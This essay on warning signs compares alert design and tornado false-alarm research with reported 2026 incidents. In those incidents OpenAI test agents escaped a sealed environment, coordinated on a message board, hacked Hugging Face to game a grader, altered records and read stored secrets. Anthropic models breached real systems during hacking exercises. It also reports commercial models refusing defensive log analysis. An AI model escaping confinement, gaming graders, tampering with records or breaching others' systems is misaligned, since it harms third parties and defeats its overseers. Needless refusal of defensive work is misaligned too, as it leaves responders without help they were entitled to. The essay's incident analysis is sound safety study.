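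The alert lacked detail partly because of its length. It was 88 characters long, and phone alerts had originally allowed only 90. Fowlkes notes that the FCC had adopted rules in 2016 to raise the limit to 360. That would have been enough to name the agency, give an arrival time and tell people to go to the middle of the nearest solid building and stay there. Wood and colleagues found that this kind of detail makes people less inclined to look for more information.

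A longer message only helps if the sender knows what to put in it. Suppose a company sells an AI agent that does the bookkeeping for 20,000 small firms. Its engineers find that the agent has been logging in to some customers' bank accounts at night without being asked, and the company wants to warn its customers within the hour.

| What people need to know | The Hawaii alert | What the company could honestly write |
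|---|---|---|
| Source | Not stated | The company itself |
| Hazard | A ballistic missile | Logins that nobody requested, cause unknown |
| Place | Hawaii | Any customer, in any country |
| Time | Not stated | Since Saturday or earlier, and perhaps still going on |
| What to do | Seek shelter immediately | Disconnect the agent, then change your bank password |

The hazard is the hardest line to fill in because the engineers can't yet tell whether the agent is misbehaving, a software bug is triggering old tasks, or a thief has stolen the agent's password. A customer who reads "cause unknown" will want to ask someone, and may well ask the agent. The place line doesn't help customers judge their own risk either. Someone in Hawaii who reads "Hawaii" knows the message applies to them, but a customer who reads that "some customers" may be affected can easily assume it means other people.

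Customers may also suspect the company of playing the matter down to protect its reputation. They might believe the warning sooner if their bank checked its own login records and then repeated it.

The advice, on the other hand, is easier to write than it was for a missile. Disconnecting the agent is the right first step whichever of the three explanations is true, and the customer loses perhaps a day's bookkeeping. It should come before changing the password, because an agent that is still connected might receive the new one. A company could draft the advice line before any incident, as Hawaii's agency now does with its correction, and then send the warning while the hazard line was still nearly blank.

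### Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

A company that warns so early will sometimes be wrong, and people in charge of warnings worry that false alarms will lead the public to ignore real ones. Fowlkes told Congress that Hawaii's alert had damaged the credibility of emergency messages in general. The best evidence on whether false alarms have this effect comes from tornadoes, because the US National Weather Service issues many tornado warnings and most turn out to be false.

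The usual measure is the false alarm ratio, the share of alarms that are false. If forecasters issue ten warnings and three tornadoes appear, the ratio is 70 percent. Forecasters can lower it by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more tornadoes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the national ratio fell from 73 to 70 percent between 2011 and 2015, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of fell from 75 to 58 percent.

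The false alarm ratio understates the gain. Assuming one warning per tornado, forecasters in 2011 issued about 203 false alarms for every 100 tornadoes that occurred (75 correct warnings ÷ 0.27, minus the 75). By 2015 they issued about 135. Residents heard a third fewer false alarms, but 17 more tornadoes in every 100 arrived without a warning. Whether the change saves lives depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

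In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that otherwise similar tornadoes hurt more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

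Survey results are less consistent. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the number of warnings nor the actual false alarm ratio in a person's county predicted whether they took protective action. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. In an earlier survey, however, the actual county ratio did predict how people responded, but not how often they thought the warnings were false. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought the system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, which made them less likely to say they would take shelter.

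LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested in a laboratory how false alarms affect people's response to warnings. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They followed the advice less when false alarms were very frequent, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

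The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties where tornadoes had struck, whereas surveys record what people say they do, and people may report behaving better than they do. A small drop in sheltering could lead to more deaths and still be too small for a survey to detect. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people ignored warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also have weaker houses or more storms at night, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences it includes.

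Lim and colleagues' strangest result may have cause and effect reversed, since people who follow warnings closely would notice more false ones and also be readier to act. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If a tornado passes three miles away, one family may feel the warning was wasted while their neighbors feel lucky.

Together, the studies suggest that false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings, but the effect is much smaller than in the fable, where the villagers stop coming altogether. Many Americans still take shelter when warned, even though about seven in ten warnings are false alarms.

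Hawaii has had no second missile warning to show whether people would act on one, so researchers have had to rely on attitudes. DeYoung's respondents expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings, so the false alert may have damaged trust mainly in missile warnings. *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed a convenience sample of 209 adults on Oahu and found that those whom the alert had made most anxious were more likely to draw up and practice an emergency plan afterward.

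Mileti and Sorensen argue that a false alarm does little harm to the next warning if someone explains to the public why it happened, which the people who issue warnings can do. The bookkeeping company in the example could do so by telling its customers within days that the logins had come from a software bug, and how its engineers had found out. Customers who had lost a day's work would then at least know what the company had seen and why it had chosen not to wait.

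## OpenAI's rogue agents of 2026 and the alerts that did not stop them

In the summer of 2026, some AI systems at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke through their restrictions and eventually broke into another company's computers. On three occasions before the break-in, someone at OpenAI saw part of what was happening. Each time, the work either continued or resumed within days.

The agents were running copies of AI models that used software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. OpenAI was training some of them and measuring what others could do in a test environment that was meant to be sealed off. The agents got out, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI did not realize until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

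### What the agents did

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26, 2026. The incident began in May, during training, when agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately started leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. The notes grew into an improvised message board, and some agents also found a way to reach the internet without permission.

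The breach began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and ended up running commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copying four private code repositories.

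The best figures on scale come from three researchers outside OpenAI: Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

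Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic grader worked, so they could pass off a cheat as a proper solution. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check for that kind of cheating, so the agents could have gotten full marks without breaking into anything.

### What staff saw and what they did

Nearly everything known about what OpenAI's staff did and thought comes from the company's own account, which describes their actions more fully than their thoughts. Some entries in the third column are therefore inferences from what they did.

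| Date (2026) | What staff saw | How they read it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not stated | Nothing recorded |
| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using the message board and moving through the network | The test did not need to stop | Let it run |
| July 4–5 | A server outage, then signs that someone had taken administrator control of the server | A security hole in one server (inferred) | Took the server offline, replaced it and closed the hole |
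| July 7 | The replacement server in service | Problem fixed (inferred) | Resumed the cyber tests |
| July 11–13 | Nothing recorded | Not applicable | Tests continued while agents breached Hugging Face |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's public notice of a security incident | OpenAI might be among the victims (inferred) | Asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | A new security alert | Unexpected behavior in a test, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the test |
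| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| July 21 | No new sign | Not applicable | Disclosed its role publicly |

By July 20, about 55 days had passed since the first observation, 23 since the first alert and 7 since the end of the breach. OpenAI dates the first observation only to around May 26.

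OpenAI doesn't identify the team that made that observation or say whether the team told anyone else. The public learned of the May activity in August, when OpenAI executives described it for the first time at a conference in Las Vegas, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026).

The people who responded on June 27 got the diagnosis largely right. They identified the test the activity came from and recognized that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue, and OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before, but the record doesn't show that anyone discovered this until July 5.

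They discovered it then because heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the server late on July 4. Responders who came to repair the server the next day found accounts and software that nobody had authorized. They had a replacement running about five and a half hours after opening a security incident, and on July 6 they reported the flaw to the company that makes the server software. Replacing the server also wiped the message board, which the leaders handling the incident did not know about. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, describes the wipe as a side effect.

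The repair did not last long. The earliest of the new test runs that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 9 p.m. UTC on July 7, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

On July 19, the alert came at 12:03 p.m., and responders began stopping the test at 5:37 p.m. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets that OpenAI had stored for its own systems, including credentials belonging to the security monitoring tool. The response was much faster than in June but still too slow to prevent this access.

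The last step, confirming the incident, went well. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the outside account where the agents kept files. This evidence was independent of the agents and OpenAI's logs, and it settled the question within a day.

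### How much time there was

The breach began on July 11, about 46 days after the first observation, 14 days after the first alert and 6 days after staff found the takeover of the server. Staff had ample time to check, so these weeks don't fit the expectation that software will move too fast for people to confirm a warning. They had early signs of the problem but never finished interpreting them.

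The expectation does fit the breach itself. Once agents could run commands on one part of Hugging Face's systems, they gained administrator-level access to several others in less than 13 hours. Anyone who first became suspicious on July 11 would have had to act that day.

Unlike delay in a flood, the weeks of delay between May and July may have made the danger worse, as well as using up the time to respond. The research model behind most of the attack was in training while the message board and the internet access existed. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards in training after getting around their restrictions, which makes a model more likely to do so again. It also found that such behavior increased during one of the training runs that produced the model. OpenAI writes in its post that this may have contributed to what the model later did in the tests.

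### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's response, so they can't confirm the table above. OpenAI set the dates they could study, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. Nearly all their data comes from July 7 or later. They could not run the research model. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their text, although they state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

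They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. After the second visit, their data covered about 30 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. By the third, they had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimated covered a little over 90 percent. Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, too much to read in six days, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. They warn that the model made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and had taken part in the incident. They took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free computing from the company.

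Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which agents had made the record differ from what had happened. The examples were small, obvious trials. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they meant to fool the automatic grader, and it rarely mentioned deceiving people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators. Either way, an operator who uses a transcript to find out what an agent did should know whether the agent could have changed it.

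### Whether any agent considered alerting a human

The agents knew about the attack before anyone at OpenAI did. Many noted in their reasoning that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for signs that an agent had considered telling a person. It found between three and six genuine cases, but none of those agents tried to do it.

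The recorded reasons for not alerting a human are mundane. One agent noted that reporting some exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another considered notifying someone but noted that it had no user to notify. Some raised their concerns with the other agents on the message board. A few refused to take part, but their refusal did not alert a human.

One agent that had recognized the attack as out of bounds wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A subject in the smoke-filled room experiment might have said something similar. The likeness may be only in the wording, since a model trained on human writing will produce human-sounding reasons whatever its internal process. No one was reading the agents' plain-text descriptions of what they were doing, but anyone at OpenAI who had read that sentence on July 11 would have understood it.

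### Whether staff explained the danger away

Normalcy bias is the obvious first possibility. The June decision seems to fit, because a hacking alert during a hacking test has an ordinary explanation. Someone sees what looks like an intruder, finds out that it is the test, and relaxes.

Unlike the students who decided that smoke was steam, though, the responders correctly concluded that the activity came from the test. They then wrongly inferred that it could continue. A correct explanation of where a warning sign comes from can reassure people as effectively as a wrong one, and it is harder to dislodge because further checking confirms it.

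Whether this was normalcy bias depends on whether staff looked for evidence against the comfortable explanation. In June they investigated the source of the alert, but OpenAI doesn't record whether they also asked how far the agents could get. In July they changed course as soon as they saw that someone had taken over the server, which people don't do when they are determined to see nothing wrong. The evidence for normalcy bias is therefore modest and rests mostly on one decision that OpenAI has not explained.

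The July 17 inquiry is even weaker evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim, which is startling only in hindsight. Any large customer would have asked the same question, and a company that reads about a break-in elsewhere will naturally picture an outside attacker. There is no record that anyone connected the notice with the server takeover 12 days earlier.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows how natural a harmless interpretation was. Its investigator had seen press reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, and assumed this might be a garbled reference to the summaries a model writes for itself during a long task, or that agents were occasionally coming across one another's files. The investigator studies AI risk and was reading about an incident that was already public. A busy engineer in May, with no news story as a prompt, could easily have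 thought the same.

### Normalization of deviance

A different explanation is that staff had seen so much misbehavior from agents that it no longer alarmed them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It occurs when an organization comes to accept repeated departures from what it once considered safe.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Vaughan studied the records, interviewed participants, and concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, although many people assumed they had knowingly broken safety rules under pressure to launch.

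Engineers first found damage to a ring after a flight in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but they concluded after analysis that there was still a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable. The shuttle flew again and came back. When more damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued that the cold would stiffen the rings. They could not prove it with the data they had, and their managers overruled them.

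Vaughan also explained why the warnings had seemed so slight at the time. Some were mixed, because a damaged ring would be followed by several flights without damage. Others were weak because the evidence was unclear. Eventually the warnings came to seem routine because the problem turned up on flight after flight.

Parts of this resemble what happened at OpenAI. The company's technical report calls cheating on tests "a common problem in training and evaluations" and notes that all current leading models do it. OpenAI adds that the line between cheating and legitimate problem-solving is hard to draw, because a clever shortcut is sometimes exactly what a developer wants. People who see agents hunting for answers every week may well have taken the message board for another such trick. That is an inference, since no one involved has described their thinking publicly. But on June 27 staff recognized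 a departure from the intended setup, considered it, and let it stand, which is close to what Vaughan described.

Other parts of the comparison don't match. The *Challenger* engineers accepted ring damage over several years, through formal reviews, and each safe landing added to their confidence. At OpenAI, the tests restarted about six weeks after the first observation, and there is no record of a review in May. OpenAI also says it has fixed the vast majority of the cheating methods it has found, which is the opposite of accepting them. Most importantly, the leaders who dealt with the July outage had not heard of the message board, so they could not have grown used to it.

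OpenAI's internal records could probably show whether Vaughan's account fits. It would fit well if responders had closed a long series of similar alerts from cyber tests before June 27, each with a note that the agents were only cheating again, but it would hardly fit if the June 27 alert was the first of its kind.

### Who knew what

The record gives more direct support to a third explanation, which is that the pieces of the picture lay with different people.

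| Group | Knew of the message board | Knew of forbidden internet access | Knew of the server takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that made the observation in May | Yes | Yes | No, it had not happened yet |
| Responders on June 27 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Leaders handling the July 5 incident | No | Not stated | Yes |

OpenAI does not describe any group as knowing all three facts before the tests resumed. Together, the facts suggest agents that cooperate, escape and seize control of the systems around them. Separately, each looks like a smaller problem with a smaller remedy. In July, for example, the leaders responded to a compromised server by replacing it.

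Unlike the students in the smoke-filled room, who all saw the same smoke, the groups at OpenAI saw different things. Even a bolder or less self-conscious person in one group would not have known what the others had seen. Vaughan found a similar problem at NASA and called it structural secrecy. Dividing up an organization's work keeps people from seeing the whole, even when no one is hiding anything, and the remedy is for each group to escalate what it sees.

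OpenAI's post lists weaknesses in how the company "responded to and escalated early warning signs of misalignment" among the causes of the incident. Misalignment is the usual term for an AI system pursuing something other than what its developers intended.

The dividing line may have run between security staff, who defend computers against intruders, and alignment staff, who study whether models behave as intended, though this is less certain. OpenAI's plans suggest it did. The company says that agents' behavior doesn't always fit the existing categories of safety and security incidents, and it promises to specify which teams must respond and who may stop a run. The handling of the July outage also suggests this division, since responders treated the outage as a server flaw, which is a security team's responsibility, and the question of why the agents had gone looking for the flaw belonged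 to someone else.

But OpenAI never identifies the team that noticed the agents in May, so the conversation that didn't happen might have been between two security groups. Planned reforms are also poor evidence of what caused the incident, because a company that has just had a serious incident tends to reform everything it can.

### What staff could not see

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, argues that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and did not show the researchers running the test what their agents were doing.

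OpenAI staff received no warning during the attack on Hugging Face, so they had none to dismiss. The company had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Before the incident, it used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but it did not run them on the cyber tests. OpenAI's timeline contains no sign that staff saw anything wrong between the restart on July 7 and the alert on July 19.

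Lack of visibility can't explain the failure to act in the weeks before. In May a team saw the message board and the internet access directly, and in June an alarm worked and responders traced it correctly. Better monitoring would have given people more of the kind of evidence they already had and did not act on. It might still have helped, because an alert containing an agent's own reasoning about an attack is much harder to misread than one about unusual network traffic.

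OpenAI claims that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI also reports that it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this behavior, so they should do well on this incident. How well they would detect a new kind of incident is unknown. A day's warning is also far less than the 46 days that a response in May would have gained.

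The explanations therefore apply to different dates. From late May to July 7, staff had the evidence, but it was divided among different people. They could see almost nothing of what was happening from July 8 to 18. Normalcy bias or normalization of deviance may explain the June 27 decision, but the published record isn't enough to distinguish between them.

### Judging the decisions in hindsight

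All of this is much easier to see after the breach. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by asking people to read about a little-known war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He also told some of them how the war had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. People tended to say the evidence pointed to the ending they had heard, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it.

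A timeline of an incident can lead readers into the same error. OpenAI's investigators started from the breach and worked backward, keeping only what had led to it. The three early signs stand out in the table above because the table leaves out everything else. OpenAI does not report how many other alerts its staff handled in those eight weeks, or how many other odd things its teams noticed in May. Overlooking the message board was a serious failure if it was one of only three oddities, but an ordinary lapse if it was one of hundreds.

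OpenAI's two publications of August 26 describe the early signals differently. The technical report says "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response, while the post says they should have, which admits fault. The difference may also matter outside the company, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena that same week. Axios takes the harsher view that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs.

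It is fairer to judge the people on duty by what they knew and the likely consequences of each choice than by the outcome. On June 27, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a channel nobody had given them and moving around a network. Pausing the run would have lost some hours of testing. They couldn't know the consequences of continuing, because they had not established how far the agents could go.

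In the responders' defense, a hacking test is bound to set off security alerts, and a team that halted it at every alert would never finish. That is a good reason not to abandon the test, but a poor reason not to pause it long enough to find out whether the agents could leave. On the facts OpenAI has published, the decision not to pause looks weak even without hindsight, though the responders may have had reasons that OpenAI has left out. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause in the most serious cases unless they can quickly show that an alert is false.

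A pause in June might not have protected Hugging Face. Staff interrupted the cyber tests in early July, with stronger evidence than they had in June, and the breach began four days after the tests resumed. Staff had closed the hole the agents had used, but they had not found out why the agents were looking for holes, or that the agents were looking together. The agents found another way out within hours, with the same tasks and the same model.

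## What the hacked organizations and other labs noticed in 2026

Hugging Face's staff didn't know about OpenAI's tests or the alerts that OpenAI's staff had traced to those tests in June. They had to rely on evidence in their own systems, yet they shut the agents out a week before OpenAI realized the agents were its own. At least two other organizations didn't notice when models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, broke into them in 2026. Anthropic didn't know about the break-ins either until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check.

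### How Hugging Face caught the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, credits the discovery to monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security signals by urgency. No single signal revealed the agents, but the software linked several weak ones that together pointed to a break-in.

Rob T. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack for heads of security. Writing for SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, he reports that each of the agents' early probes fell below the level at which staff would normally escalate it.

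Security researchers told TechCrunch that the attack on Hugging Face was loud and used old techniques, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. But most of what the agents tried failed, and the many failures made the successes hard to spot. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's description of a successful path "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones."

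At OpenAI, different teams each held part of the evidence. Hugging Face fed its signals into one system that could compare them, which probably helped it recognize a break-in within days. Its task was also easier, because an intruder on a company's internal servers is always a problem, whereas odd behavior in a hacking test may be what the test is meant to produce.

### An alert that paged nobody

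The agents entered Hugging Face's internal systems on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents gained administrator control over several groups of servers at 22:43 UTC that Saturday. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access, so they had that control for up to 39 hours. By noze's daily counts, about two thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered took place on Saturday and Sunday.

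An alert probably fired but didn't reach anyone in time. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, writes that the monitoring software connected the signals correctly but didn't raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team, which delayed the response. The summary by noze also says that the priority wasn't raised, but it says the signals were never connected during the attack.

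Hugging Face says that linking the signals exposed the break-in. This favors Hatagale's version, although both versions could be right if the software made the link late. The company's list of repairs includes a change to its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes, "any day of the week." It probably wouldn't have added those words if the alert had reached someone on Saturday. Neither summary gives the time of the alert, so they don't show how many of the 39 hours a page would have saved.

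Normalcy bias can't explain this part of the delay, because the people who could act on the danger hadn't heard about it. Software had detected it and perhaps interpreted it correctly.

### What Hugging Face believed about the attacker

By July 16, Hugging Face had concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company did not know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

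Hugging Face quickly recognized the AI instead of mistaking it for something more familiar, such as a human hacker. This was perhaps because the industry had been predicting attacks of this kind, as Hugging Face noted. But it still assumed the attacker wanted to break in, and neither of its suggestions allowed for a developer's own test getting out of control.

One cue suggested that the attacker was not hostile. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, noticed that whenever the agents sent the company's cloud services a destructive command, they ran it as a simulation that changed nothing. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes him calling this a detail "I keep coming back to." A careful thief might do the same, so the cue alone would not have settled the question.

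Hugging Face changed its mind once it had better evidence. Chief executive Clément Delangue said on July 21, the day OpenAI came forward, that the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The mistake probably made little difference to Hugging Face, which would have had to close the security holes and replace its passwords and keys no matter who was responsible. It may have mattered more to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had identified the source on July 13, OpenAI might have stopped its test before the agents read its own stored secrets on July 19.

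### The models that would not read the logs

Hugging Face's responders knew that someone had broken in, but they still had to confirm how far the intruder had gone and what it had taken. The attack logs contained more than 17,000 events, too many to read by hand in the time available. The responders gave the logs to commercial AI models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

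The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. A plain search of the logs had recovered only about a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. The team used GLM-5.2 to work out how the agents had disguised their data, and then found the rest. A company that had relied on the plain search would have badly underestimated its losses.

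Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals, but it says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. If it had had no other model to use, the refusals could have delayed it by days. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a program that gives approved organizations access for cyber defense, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That may help with the next attack, but a company that applies only after a break-in will still lose time.

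The responders had good evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used as a base, then compared them with records from its own platform. Those records gave it a second source that didn't depend on the agents' account of what they had done.

The team also acted before it had confirmed everything. The agents had left pieces of test code that looked just like real malicious software. According to Lee, the team couldn't tell the two apart, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

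### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic also tests how well its models can hack. On Thursday, July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began searching its records for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off. It found transcripts in which this might have happened and halted all its cybersecurity tests that day. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday, July 27, it notified the three affected organizations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment was involved.

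Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on July 30, 2026. It had reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organization. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days, but Anthropic found them within about a day of starting to look.

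In the transcripts of all six runs, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time, or checking for internet access before the tests began, would have helped expose the problem sooner. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the environment was offline because of a misunderstanding between them, so neither had an obvious reason to look for real victims.

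Anthropic stopped its tests because it suspected something was wrong, without waiting for confirmation. OpenAI's staff had let their test continue after the June 27 alert. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since Anthropic's staff had just read about what could happen if they didn't stop.

By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the activity. They may have had less to notice than Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents made thousands of attempts, because each of Anthropic's incidents involved one to four runs. In the most serious incident, a model gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

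OpenAI's agents had also entered four accounts at other online services. Forlini reports that OpenAI promised to notify the services' owners, which suggests that it didn't expect all of them to already know about it.

Automatic security checks at PyPI, a public registry from which programmers download code, did respond to one of Anthropic's incidents. A model had uploaded harmful software to the registry, and the checks removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The checks limited the damage without anyone needing to know that an AI model had written the software, or why.

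### How three models read the signs

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player tries to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that the network was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had internet access.

| Model | Sign that the target was real | How the model read it | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It had reached the systems of a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Real, though in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise | Continued |
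| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It was publishing software on a registry that appeared to be public | Possibly real, then simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model (one run) | A machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | Simulated for most of the run, then real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 started by reasoning, correctly, that if this was the real internet, publishing the software would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then checked the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It didn't recognize the organizations that had issued them, although they were genuine, and took this as evidence of a simulation. It also took the 2026 date on the computers as proof that someone had staged the scene. The correct date probably looked wrong because a model's knowledge largely ends with its training data.

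Mythos 5 never reconsidered its assumption that it was in an exercise. When automated security scanners downloaded its software, it took them for actors following a script. Anthropic believes a human player would probably have realized much earlier that this was no longer an exercise, because the model had to get around obstacles such as needing a phone number to open an email account.

### Whether the models showed normalcy bias

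The ordinary explanation for anything a model meets in a practice exercise is that it isn't real. Mythos 5 is the closest case to normalcy bias because it fitted each new sign into that explanation, much as the office worker in the South Tower took the paper in the air for confetti. It checked the certificates and the date, but against its own outdated memory, so neither check was independent.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In all four runs, it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued anyway. This resembles OpenAI's decision on June 27, which also followed a correct diagnosis. Anthropic concludes that the models that continued after recognizing a real system did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its more detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

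The comparison with people is weakest in that Anthropic had told the models they were offline, while nobody had told the students in the smoke-filled room that the smoke was fake. A closer human equivalent would be an employee who is told there will be a fire drill at ten o'clock and smells smoke at ten. Hacking exercises also commonly include realistic details, so looking real isn't strong evidence that a target is real. The models' assumption was reasonable at the start of a run, but much less reasonable once Opus 4.7 had recognized a real company's systems.

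The models' incentives were different too. Normalcy bias usually describes people who fail to protect themselves, but here the danger was to strangers, and the task gave the models a reason to keep going. People in doubt also tend to ask someone, but Anthropic's account of the six runs doesn't mention any model trying to ask a person whether the target was real.

The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. The models faced different exercises and different clues, and two of them appear in only one run each. The research model had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a real company's application before it stopped. Anthropic has an interest in a hopeful interpretation, and it was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published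 its account.

### What one disclosure did for the others

Anthropic says it began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure. The effect of Hugging Face's announcement on OpenAI is less certain, because the July 19 alert might have led OpenAI's staff to the stolen credentials anyway. Meta also reported a case, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search.

Anthropic's search differs from ordinary confirmation-seeking because OpenAI's disclosure contained no evidence about Claude. The disclosure showed that a model could get out of a test environment without its developer noticing. That gave other developers a specific hazard to look for and made it reasonable to check whether their own models had done the same.

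The disclosure also made the search manageable by giving reviewers something specific to look for. A reviewer looking for anything wrong in 141,006 transcripts would have almost nowhere to start, but staff and software can check whether any model reached the internet. Such a specific search mostly finds incidents like the one that prompted it, however. Anthropic looked for internet access during cybersecurity tests, so it could easily have missed a model that misbehaved in some other way or in another kind of test.

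An earlier disclosure might have helped OpenAI too. If Anthropic had found its first incidents in April and published them within a week, as it did in July, OpenAI's responders would have known by June 27 that a model in a hacking test had already broken into a real company. They might then have paused the run to find out how far their own agents could go.

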